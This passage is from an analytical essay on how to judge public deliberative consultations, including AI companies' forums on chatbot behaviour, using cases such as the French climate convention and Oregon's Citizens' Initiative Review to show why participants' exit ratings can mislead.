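Of the four countries' participants, Brazilians rated the forum highest and learned the least, as measured by this test. They started with the lowest scores, so they had the most room to improve. On the question of how chatbots work, slightly fewer of them gave the right answer after the weekend than before it.

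Even taken with the Harvard result, data from four countries can't show that people who enjoy a forum learn less from it. If ratings and learning were unrelated, there would still be a one in four chance that the country with the highest ratings had the smallest gain. The countries also differed in many other ways. Brazilian participants averaged 39 years old and Germans 52, and 78% of Brazilians already thought AI had a positive impact, compared with 50% of Americans. Country averages don't show what happened to individuals either. The Brazilians who gave the forum a 10 may have learned more than those who gave it a 6, even if Brazil as a whole learned less than Germany.

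National response styles may explain part of the pattern. People in some countries choose the top of a rating scale more readily than people in others, whatever the question, and survey researchers have often found this tendency in Latin America. Before the forum, Brazilian participants gave an average of 7.7 out of 10 to a proposal that chatbots should present the trade-offs on a topic from the country where they were created, while Germans gave it 5.1. That gap may reflect response style, but it could also be a real difference of opinion. Brazilians also didn't agree with everything. Only about half thought that chatbots were saving companies a lot of time and resources by automating tasks, compared with over 70% in each of the other countries.

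An organiser could measure response style by having participants in every country rate the same description of an imaginary, mediocre forum. If Brazilians gave it 7 and Germans gave it 5, a two-point gap in their ratings of the real forum would be very weak evidence that they viewed it differently. A simpler check would be whether, within each country, people who gave higher ratings also improved more on the test. Stanford surveyed participants before and after the event, so it should have the data for this.

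The test has weaknesses too. Chang and colleagues found that gains on some questions went with a fall in "don't know" answers, and took this as a sign of new knowledge. It could partly be new confidence. If 20% of participants stopped answering "don't know" and guessed among four options instead, the share of correct answers would rise by

20% × ¼ = 5 points

without anybody having learned anything. Five factual questions also can't measure what people learned about each other's views, which may be what some of them valued most.

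A randomised trial avoids some of these difficulties. Carman and colleagues (2015), in *Effectiveness of public deliberation methods for gathering input on issues in healthcare*, randomly assigned Americans to one of four ways of deliberating about medical evidence, or to a control group that only read the background material. The methods differed in length and in how people interacted. The researchers measured knowledge and attitudes before and after, and asked those who deliberated how valuable the experience was and whether it had affected their opinions. Deliberating raised knowledge more than reading alone did. However, Rahimzadeh, Longo and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the quality of deliberative stakeholder consultations involving allied health professionals*, note that brief deliberations produced no statistically significant change in people's preferences on healthcare decisions.

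The reading group is the most useful part of this design because it had the same information and took the same test twice, so any extra gain in the other groups must come from deliberating. Meta's published table covers only people who attended the forum, and some of their improvement may come from the briefing materials or from seeing the questions before. Random assignment should also make the groups similar in age, education and response style, unlike the participants in the four countries. With ratings and test scores for each method, researchers can check whether the method people valued most also taught them the most.

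### What transcripts show about discussions

Researchers can check claims about a discussion by recording it. De Vries, Stanczyk and colleagues (2010) noted in *Assessing the quality of democratic deliberation* that few people had tried to measure the quality of deliberative sessions. They studied groups in Michigan that discussed whether someone else may consent to medical research on behalf of a person with dementia, and assessed whether participants took part equally, respected one another's opinions, considered what was best for society and gave reasons for their positions. They used data from the sessions themselves, which matters because few people can judge whether their own reasons are good.

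Their work led to *A Framework for Assessing the Quality of Democratic Deliberation* (De Vries, Stanczyk and colleagues, 2011) and to a questionnaire that other researchers have borrowed, some of them using little else from the work. In *Communication of Pharmacogenomic test results and treatment plans in pediatric oncology*, a study of consultations with parents, the researchers considered the deliberation good enough if participants rated the process highly, so a bad discussion that people enjoyed would pass.

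Rahimzadeh and colleagues held six consultations with staff at two Canadian hospitals about a new test for brain tumours in children. They used the same questionnaire but also counted turns and words. The median rating for the fairness of the process was between 9 and 10 out of 10 in every group. In one group of ten, a single person took more than 40% of the turns, over four times an equal share, yet the average fairness rating was 9.3. The imbalance was smaller in a group of four, where one person spoke more than 40% of the words and an equal share would have been 25%. That group's average rating was 10.

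In another group, of 14 people, about two said nothing at all, and the average was 9.6. If everyone answered, the ratings fell short of a perfect score by a total of about

14 × (10 − 9.6) = 5.6 points

Even if the two silent people accounted for the whole shortfall, they must have averaged about 7. They may have been happy to listen, or they may have felt unable to speak in front of senior colleagues and thought that was normal. The ratings can't show which, and without the transcript, nobody would have thought to ask.

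Mannarini and Fedi (2018), in *Using Quali-Quantitative Indicators for Assessing the Quality of Citizen Participation*, found a similar gap between jurors' accounts and their recorded discussions in three Italian citizen juries. Two juries discussed giving more power to the regions, and the third discussed a plan for a biomass plant in Castelfranco. They coded 2,133 turns of speech. Facilitators took almost a third of the turns, some jurors spoke only once in a session, and hardly anyone introduced a new argument. Yet in interviews, jurors described the process as democratic and open.

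The jurors had noticed the imbalance. Several said that some people had dominated, and put it down to personality or knowledge. They also correctly identified the experts, rather than each other, as the reason they had changed their minds. So these jurors reported the facts fairly well but didn't think that unequal participation made the process unfair. An evaluator who does think so needs to ask about dominance directly.

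The interviews may still be too favourable, because the team interviewed only 27 of the 114 jurors, and all 27 had agreed to further contact. In Castelfranco, the authorities had made decisions about the plant before they called the jury, a serious defect that a transcript of the discussion might not show.

### Observers in Oregon

The most thorough comparison comes from the Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review, in which a panel of voters studies a ballot measure and writes a one-page statement for the official voters' pamphlet. *Did They Deliberate?* (Knobloch, Gastil and colleagues, 2013) evaluated the first two panels, held in 2010. Each had 24 members and lasted five days. One considered a measure to lengthen sentences for repeat sex offenders and drunk drivers, and the other considered a measure to license suppliers of medical marijuana. Three researchers watched each panel and graded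 it from A to F on ten criteria, and the panellists filled in a daily questionnaire.

The observers and the panellists agreed about the chance to speak. The observers gave both panels an A for it. In the sentencing panel, 21 of the 24 members said on all five days that they'd had enough opportunity to express their views. In the marijuana panel, only one person said otherwise, and only on one day. Each panel had one outspoken member whom others sometimes found domineering, and panellists praised the moderators for handling this.

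Panellists judged the information they heard more favourably than the observers did. The observers gave it grades in the B range, partly because speakers made claims without evidence. For example, supporters of longer sentences said that every dollar spent on prison saved four dollars but never backed this up, and critics later produced a chart that put the net saving at three cents. Still, by the end of the week every panellist reported having heard enough information to decide how to write the statement. They may have had enough for that purpose, since the researchers checked each claim in the finished statements and found no inaccuracies. The panellists who supported the measure had left out the four-dollar figure because they couldn't verify it.

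Observers and panellists differed most on the discussion of values. The observers again gave grades in the B range, because panellists had picked the main issues on the first evening and couldn't change them after learning more. All but one member of the marijuana panel and most of the sentencing panel rated the discussion "good" or "excellent". One panellist had noticed the same problem, writing on the Wednesday that some of the ideas they had chosen on the first evening no longer seemed important, but the ratings mostly didn't reflect it.

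These grades aren't fully independent of the ratings. Knobloch and colleagues used the questionnaires as well as their own observations, and for mutual respect they gave the most weight to what panellists said. This was reasonable because feeling respected is a large part of being respected, but it meant that the grade for respect would partly agree with the ratings because it was based on them. Gastil had also advised on a similar process before. The fact-checking is stronger evidence because it didn't depend on anyone's impression of the week.

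### What participants report accurately

These comparisons suggest that participants are most reliable about their own treatment, such as whether they got to speak. They also admit when they are confused. On an average day in Oregon, about a third of the sentencing panel reported trouble following the discussion at least occasionally, and the observers' grade for comprehension also left room for improvement. Participants can usually tell when someone dominates, too, if they are asked about it.

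Participants are much less reliable about how much they learned, whether the information was complete and whether the group reasoned well. *Assessing the Quality of an Online Democratic Deliberation* describes a deliberation about who should get critical care in a pandemic. All 46 people who answered the questionnaire responded positively about learning and comprehension, a clear ceiling effect. 83% gave positive answers about the use of correct information, and the researchers took this to suggest that participants had shared more correct information than incorrect. But a person who believes a false claim will report that it was correct, so only a fact-check like the one in Oregon can show whether the information was accurate.

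Participants are also unreliable in reporting whether they changed their minds, as the MIT experiment on invented decisions found. The Oregon researchers worried that panellists would feel committed to any opinions they gave at the start, so they waited until the end of the week and asked people to recall what they had thought. The precaution was reasonable, but it makes their figures for changes of opinion depend on memory. Meta's forum provides better evidence because it asked the same questions before and after.

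Observers can also be wrong. *Development of a self-report instrument for measuring in-class student engagement* reports that pretending to take part is a significant problem among students and that teachers can easily miss it. Someone watching a forum could likewise mistake a participant's well-timed nods for engagement, and a private questionnaire is a better way to detect the pretence.

### Why ratings can come out too high

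Participants who know the truth may still not report it on the form. Some people agree with statements out of habit, as probably happened in Meta's Indian wearables forum. Organisers can detect this by wording some statements so that agreeing with them is critical of the process. Mannarini and Fedi did this by asking jurors whether the jury had discouraged divergent ideas. A more exact method is to give a random half of participants the statement "I had enough time to speak" and the other half "I did not have enough time to speak". If 85% agree with the first version and 35% with the second, about a fifth of people would apparently have agreed with whichever version they were given.

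Other participants want to please the sponsor, and the link between social desirability and satisfaction in the DeepMind study may reflect this. A sponsoring company can estimate the effect by having its own staff collect a random half of the questionnaires while an independent body collects the other half anonymously. If ratings in the company's half average a point higher, its published ratings are probably too high by at least that much, because even the anonymous group may feel some loyalty to the company.

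Gratitude is hard to separate from a fair assessment, because people who were paid well for a pleasant weekend may feel it would be mean to criticise it. To test the effect of payment, an organiser can randomly assign people to receive $100 or $200 and compare their ratings. If the higher payment raises ratings, paying less isn't necessarily the answer, since payment brings in people who couldn't otherwise take part. The effect of attention is harder to test because attention is part of what a forum offers. An organiser could give a comparison group the same hours, small groups and friendly staff, but a subject on which the company wants no advice. If this group were just as satisfied, the ratings would mostly reflect the pleasure of being looked after.

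People may also rate an event highly to justify the effort they put into it, as the EPA's negotiators may have done. Effort doesn't always raise ratings, since students in the more demanding classes of the Harvard experiment gave lower ones. But those students hadn't chosen the format, and people mainly feel a need to justify effort they chose, as forum volunteers did. To test this, organisers could randomly assign people to a one-day or a two-day version and have both groups rate the same opening session after they finish. If the two-day group rated it more highly, effort would be one likely reason, although a good second day could also have improved their memory of the first.

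The last source of inflation needs no dishonesty or wishful thinking at all. Unhappy people leave, and the survey at the end reaches only those who stay. Suppose 100 people start a forum, 80 finish it and give it an average of 8, and the 20 who left would have given it 4. The true mean is

(80 × 8 + 20 × 4) ÷ 100 = 7.2

The organiser doesn't know what ratings the 20 people who left would have given, but can work out the limits. If all 20 had given 0, the mean for all 100 participants would be 6.4, and if all had given 10, it would be 8.4. Publishing that range is more honest than publishing the mean of 8 from the 80 who stayed.

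The range is too wide to be useful when most people don't respond. In *Examining Discursive Features in Crowdsourced Deliberation*, 30% of the registered participants answered a survey about the quality of an online deliberation, for a chance to win a gift card. If 30% of participants gave an average rating of 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, the average for all participants could be anywhere from 2.4 to 9.4. In the Harvard experiment, by contrast, only 8 of the 157 students opted out or failed to finish, far too few to reverse a gap of half a standard deviation.

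It is hard to tell how much drop-out affected Meta's chatbot forum. Chang and colleagues count 1,545 participants, of whom 1,541 completed the final survey. Either almost everyone stayed for the whole weekend of online meetings, or those who left early weren't counted as participants, and the recruitment figures don't show which. Organisers can avoid this doubt by publishing attendance at the start and end of each session. They can also ask for a quick rating after every session, so that anyone who leaves on Saturday night has already given at least one. Those who don't come back can be sent a single question.

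## Do ratings hold over time and for people who did not take part?

Even if organisers reached everyone who dropped out, they would usually be asking before the sponsor had responded to the advice. Evaluators rarely ask participants again months later, as they would need to do to find out whether those participants still have a good opinion after the response. Members of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate did get to rate the response to their advice, and they rated it harshly.

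### How French members marked their government

President Emmanuel Macron announced the convention in 2019, after months of protests by the "yellow vests" against a planned rise in the carbon tax and other measures they thought unfair to the poor. Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues (2022) attended as accredited observers for *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy*. About 150 randomly chosen people met for seven three-day sessions between October 2019 and June 2020 to find ways of cutting France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or to the government. He promised far more than Meta, which says only that its forums will "inform" its decisions.

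In *Des citoyennes délibératives et des citoyens délibératifs*, Apouey, Fourniau and Tournus (2022) report how members rated their own experience. The table shows some of those ratings alongside the marks members gave at an extra session in February 2021, two weeks after the government submitted its climate bill. All scales run from 0 to 10.

| Date | What members rated | Answers | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
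| October 2019 | Others listened to me with respect, even if they disagreed | 117 | 8.6 |
| October 2019 | I felt free to express my views | 134 | 8.0 |
| October 2019 | I had all the time I needed to speak | 134 | 6.5 |
| November 2019 | I could contribute to my group's discussions and conclusions | 94 | 7.7 |
| June 2020 | Confidence that the government would take account of our decisions | 91 | 6.2 |
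| February 2021 | The government's follow-up on our proposals | 96 | 3.3 |
| February 2021 | Whether the follow-up would let France meet the 40% target fairly | 92 | 2.5 |
| February 2021 | The convention's contribution to fighting climate change in France | 84 | 6.0 |
| February 2021 | Whether citizens' assemblies can improve democratic life | 98 | 7.6 |

An organiser who saw only the early answers would have called the convention a success, and as an experience it was one, but could not have predicted the later score of 3.3. Even the most relevant question, about the government's intentions, had an average above the midpoint in June 2020. A week after that session, Macron accepted 146 of the 149 proposals and rejected three, including a lower speed limit on motorways. A survey taken that evening might well have found members even more confident. The government then reworked the proposals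 into a bill that, by its own estimate, would achieve between half and two-thirds of the target.

Some members were probably protesting when they gave their marks. Giraudet and colleagues noticed that about 20 ballots gave zero again and again, however closely the government had followed the proposal in question. Without 20 zeros, the mark for the follow-up would have been

(96 × 3.3) ÷ (96 − 20) ≈ 4.2

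which is still below the midpoint. Marks for the separate themes were similar, from 3.4 for housing to 4.1 for governance, according to Natura Sciences. Members were also voting in public, just before parliament debated the bill, so a low mark was a way of putting pressure on the government. Later ratings draw on more information than exit ratings do, but people can have reasons to make them too low, just as they have reasons to make exit ratings too high.

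Low marks don't measure actual influence either, and a consultation that disappointed its participants may have changed more than one that satisfied them. LSE's *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate*, an independent analysis, found that 20% of the convention's recommendations had been implemented and that it had more effect on policy than people generally assume. That is about 30 proposals, probably more than most consultations achieve. Members had hoped that nearly all their proposals would be implemented, and they gave their marks five months before parliament agreed on the final law.

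The organisers did well to have the convention's own technical and legal advisers report, before members voted, on how closely the government had followed each measure, so members didn't have to rely on the government's account of itself. Participants in an AI consultation usually have to rely on the company's own account of what it did.

Members' confidence in the government also seems to have risen during the convention, from 5.3 at the start to 6.2 in June 2020. But 155 people answered the first time and only 91 the last time, and Apouey and colleagues point out that this alone could explain the rise. Suppose that the 91 had all answered the first survey too, and that their average had been 6.2 all along. The other 64 must then have started at

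(155 × 5.3 − 91 × 6.2) ÷ 64 ≈ 4.0

which is quite believable. Perhaps nobody became more confident and the doubters just stopped filling in the form. Organisers who want to know whether opinions changed need to match each person's answers over time, and not merely compare averages.

### Liking the format and doubting the sponsor

The 7.6 may be the most surprising number in the French table, because members who thought the government had largely failed them still believed that citizens' assemblies could improve democracy.

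Britain's climate assembly shows much the same pattern. One of the people who led it writes in an article on Resilience that researchers surveyed members again in April 2021, about a year after the assembly's meetings, and in September 2022. Involve, a charity that helped run the assembly, reports that between 89% and 94% of members agreed that governments should use citizens' assemblies more often, and that this view hadn't weakened since the assembly ended. Members' belief that the recommendations would influence government policy had fallen.

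People can evidently keep a high opinion of a format while losing faith in its sponsor. This is a reason for care if an AI company asks participants whether they would like more forums of the same kind, because they may well say yes even if they think the company ignored the last one.

Effects on more general attitudes, such as trust in politics and political efficacy, are harder to track over time. In a meta-analysis of quantitative studies, Theuwis, van Ham and Jacobs found that taking part in participatory processes tends to have positive effects on people's attitudes. Whether these effects last is much less certain. Van der Does and Jacquet reviewed 60 studies, published between 1999 and 2018, of the long-term effects of citizens' panels on participants and their effects on people who never took part. They judged most of the evidence tentative because there was so little of it. Averages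 across many processes also combine cases where the authorities acted on the advice with cases where they didn't, and in France and Britain members' later opinions seem to have depended on whether the authorities acted.

### How participants become frustrated

Fernández-Martínez, García-Espín and Jiménez-Sánchez (2020), in *Participatory frustration*, used six cases in Spanish cities to describe four ways that people who join an official participatory process become disenchanted: their expectations are too high, the design fails and nobody fixes it, the results are poor, or the process ends abruptly.

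Poor design is the only failure likely to lower exit survey ratings, because participants experience it during the event. Poor results and abrupt endings mostly come after participants complete the survey. Inflated expectations probably raise the ratings, since a participant who is sure that the company will adopt her group's proposal has good reason to report a strong sense of influence. An unusually high influence score could therefore be a warning, especially if the sponsor has promised very little.

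The French convention fits two of these routes. Macron's "without filter" promise raised expectations that almost no government could have met, and members then thought the results were poor. AI companies have mostly been more careful about what they promise, which gives participants less reason to feel betrayed. Before the event begins, organisers can still correct anyone who expects too much.

A sponsor that ignores advice can also lose support among people who did not take part. *Can the Use of Minipublics Backfire?* (Van Dijk and Lefevere, 2023) reports a survey experiment with 3,102 people in Belgium. A minipublic is a small group of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who deliberate on behalf of the public. Compared with leaving the decision to elected representatives, consulting a minipublic tended to raise political support if the government adopted all the recommendations, but lowered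 it if the government didn't adopt them. A company that consults the public and then does what it had already planned could therefore end up with less support than if it had never asked. However, people may expect less of a company than of a government, and most will never find out what a company's forum recommended.

### Whether outsiders share participants' approval

Coglianese points out that a survey of participants leaves out the other people affected. This would matter less if outsiders trusted the participants' judgment. Some political theorists think they do, since nobody has time to study every issue and people might sensibly trust a group of ordinary citizens who have studied one of them. Germann, Marien and Muradova found that involving a citizens' panel can make a decision seem more legitimate to people who did not take part.

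In an experiment, however, researchers tell people about the panel. Outside an experiment, approval can spread only if people have heard of the panel and think its members are like them. Giraudet and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 French people in the spring of 2020 and another 1,000 that autumn. The share who had heard of the convention rose from 22% to 42%. Of those who had heard of it by the autumn, 74% doubted that its members were representative. Respondents also tended to think the government would take up only the measures it liked.

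Yet more than 65% supported each of the measures that members had proposed for a referendum. Most respondents had never heard of the convention, so its approval can't have persuaded them. They presumably just liked the measures, so their support isn't an endorsement of the convention. Support also stayed about the same between the two surveys while awareness nearly doubled, which suggests that knowing about the convention made little difference.

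Other polls were more favourable. Apouey and colleagues cite one from June 2020, just after the convention published its report, in which three in five French people thought the convention could legitimately make proposals on behalf of the whole country. A network of climate campaigners commissioned the poll, but both results could be right, because people can think a group is unrepresentative and still see no harm in letting it make proposals, particularly if others make the decisions.

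Members and outsiders differed most over whether randomly chosen citizens can deliberate productively on complex political questions. Among members, 87% were confident that they could, compared with 32% of the general public in the spring and 28% in the autumn. The members answered at the opening session, before they had deliberated, so the experience can't have convinced them. People who already believed in this kind of exercise were more likely to accept the invitation. At similar regional conferences in France in 2019, about 80% of participants were this confident when they arrived and 85% when they left. A company that reports 85% at the end of its forum would be right about its participants, but most of them might have held that opinion before they arrived.

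The members themselves doubted that outsiders would agree with them. They could have asked for a referendum on their main legislative proposals, but between 60% and 80% voted against doing so. Members commonly argued that the public wouldn't be as "enlightened" as they had become, or that people would use the vote to pass judgement on Macron. Some also dreaded having to campaign. These worries are understandable, but the views of a group that fears a public vote aren't a very good guide to whether the public would accept its conclusions.

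### When AI runs the discussion

Consultations about AI have a further difficulty with people who did not take part, because organisers often use AI or other software to run them. Stanford's platform prompts quiet people to speak, and Konya and colleagues used GPT-4 to draft policy clauses. In *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) tested how people react to the prospect of AI being used in deliberation.

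The survey covered 1,850 adults in Germany, with quotas for age, gender, region and education to match the population. Each person read short descriptions of six tasks, drawn at random from a list of twelve that included summarising contributions, checking facts and flagging disruptive behaviour. Three of the six tasks, also chosen at random, were described as done by AI and the other three as done by humans. After each description, people rated how interested they would be in taking part, on a seven-point scale. They also responded to five statements about the quality of the process, such as whether they trusted it and whether people like them would struggle to be heard.

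| | Human beings do the task | AI does the task | Drop in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part above the midpoint | 47.4% | 40.0% | 0.30 points (0.15 SD) |
| Expected quality above the midpoint | 56.9% | 47.5% | 0.29 points (0.22 SD) |

The effects are modest, but the fall in willingness means about one in six people who would have come to a human-run discussion would stay away from one run by AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also examined why 761 people had shown little or no interest at least once. Distrust or fear of AI accounted for 45% of them, and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans.

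The drop was far from even. People's attitudes to technology in general made no difference to it, but their attitudes to AI did. Each extra point on a scale of how risky people thought AI was for society increased the drop in willingness by 0.13. For someone two points more worried than average, the drop would be roughly

0.30 + (2 × 0.13) = 0.56

and for someone two points less worried, it would be

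0.30 − (2 × 0.13) = 0.04

or almost nothing. AI moderation therefore puts off the people who are most worried about AI, and a forum on how AI should behave can hardly afford to lose them.

Losing them could also make the exit ratings look better. Suppose that a human-run forum attracts 474 people, of whom 400 rate it 8 out of 10 and 74 worriers rate it 5. The average is

(400 × 8 + 74 × 5) ÷ 474 ≈ 7.5

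If the organiser switches to AI moderation, the 74 worried people stay at home, and the others rate the process as they did before, the average rises to 8. Nobody is happier with the process, and 74 people have lost their say. Unlike people who drop out halfway, they never appear in the attendance figures, so the organiser can't correct for their absence afterwards.

People in the experiment read only a sentence or two about each task and didn't try an AI moderator. They also saw the AI and human versions side by side, which may have made the contrast more noticeable than it would be in an invitation. Other researchers have found that people who take part in an AI-run process sometimes prefer its output to that of human facilitators. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch reply that those people had agreed to take part, often for payment. Both findings can be true, and if they are, participants' satisfaction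 is no evidence that the people who declined would have been satisfied too.

A survey by the Collective Intelligence Project got a more favourable result for AI than the German study did, but it recruited different people and asked different questions. Its 1,103 participants, from 69 countries, were more likely to want help from AI than from a human with several kinds of civic decision. On how to spend local taxes, 47.8% chose AI help and 28.0% chose human help. Participants joined through Prolific, a website for recruiting people to online studies, and 67% were under 35. They are probably more used to AI than most people, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that regular AI users were slightly less put off by AI facilitation. An AI that explains an issue while you make up your own mind also has a smaller role than one that moderates your argument with other people. Only 9.5% of the participants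 were comfortable sending an AI to a meeting in their place.

### A few thousand participants and a billion users

More than a billion people use AI systems, and Meta's largest AI forum had 1,545 participants, about one for every 650,000 users. A properly random sample of that size can estimate what share of a population holds an opinion to within about 2.5 percentage points, whether the population is a million or a billion, so the small ratio isn't the main problem.

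This works for opinions about chatbots, which everyone in the population can have, but not for satisfaction with a forum that the other billion people never attended. If 87% of participants found a forum valuable, there is no corresponding percentage of all users for that figure to estimate. An organiser can estimate how many users would accept the resulting norm if they knew how the company had arrived at it, but that takes a separate survey of people who weren't there. The survey could ask a random sample of users whether they think the norm deserves to be followed. Some should first read an honest description of the forum, including who paid for it and who made the final decision, while the rest read only about the norm. The difference between the two groups would show how much the forum adds to the norm's acceptance, which the French surveys couldn't show.

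Even a perfectly representative sample of AI users would miss people affected by AI they don't use. An employer's AI model may sort the application of someone who has never opened a chatbot. A man whose elderly father confides in an AI companion has a stake in how it behaves. Organisers rarely look for such people. Meta's chatbot forum recruited from online survey panels, and the Collective Intelligence Project's survey was open only to people with reliable internet access. To include non-users, organisers would have to set aside places for them and recruit some participants by phone, post or in person.

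People who expect nothing from a consultation are probably missing as well. In the same survey, 48.7% of participants said one of the main things keeping them from having a say in their community's decisions was that their view wouldn't change anything. People who think this about their own community are unlikely to give up a weekend to advise a technology company. Those who accept are likely to be more hopeful, so their sense of influence will be higher than the public's before the event starts.

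None of the AI consultations described so far has published participant ratings collected after the sponsor acted, so we don't yet know whether the people who rated Meta's forums so highly would still do so if they knew what Meta had done with their advice. They might be pleasantly surprised, or they might be disappointed, as the French participants were.

Stanford's lab could run a fairly inexpensive test before making its promised calls about Meta's response. It could divide participants at random into two groups and send both groups the questions they answered at the end of their forum, along with new ones about influence. One group would answer before hearing Meta's response and the other afterwards. If both groups gave lower ratings than they had at the forum, their enthusiasm from the weekend had probably faded. If only the second group did, the cause would be Meta's response. An independent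 body should write the summary of that response, as the French convention's advisers did, because participants who hear only the company's version may end up rating how well the company presents it.
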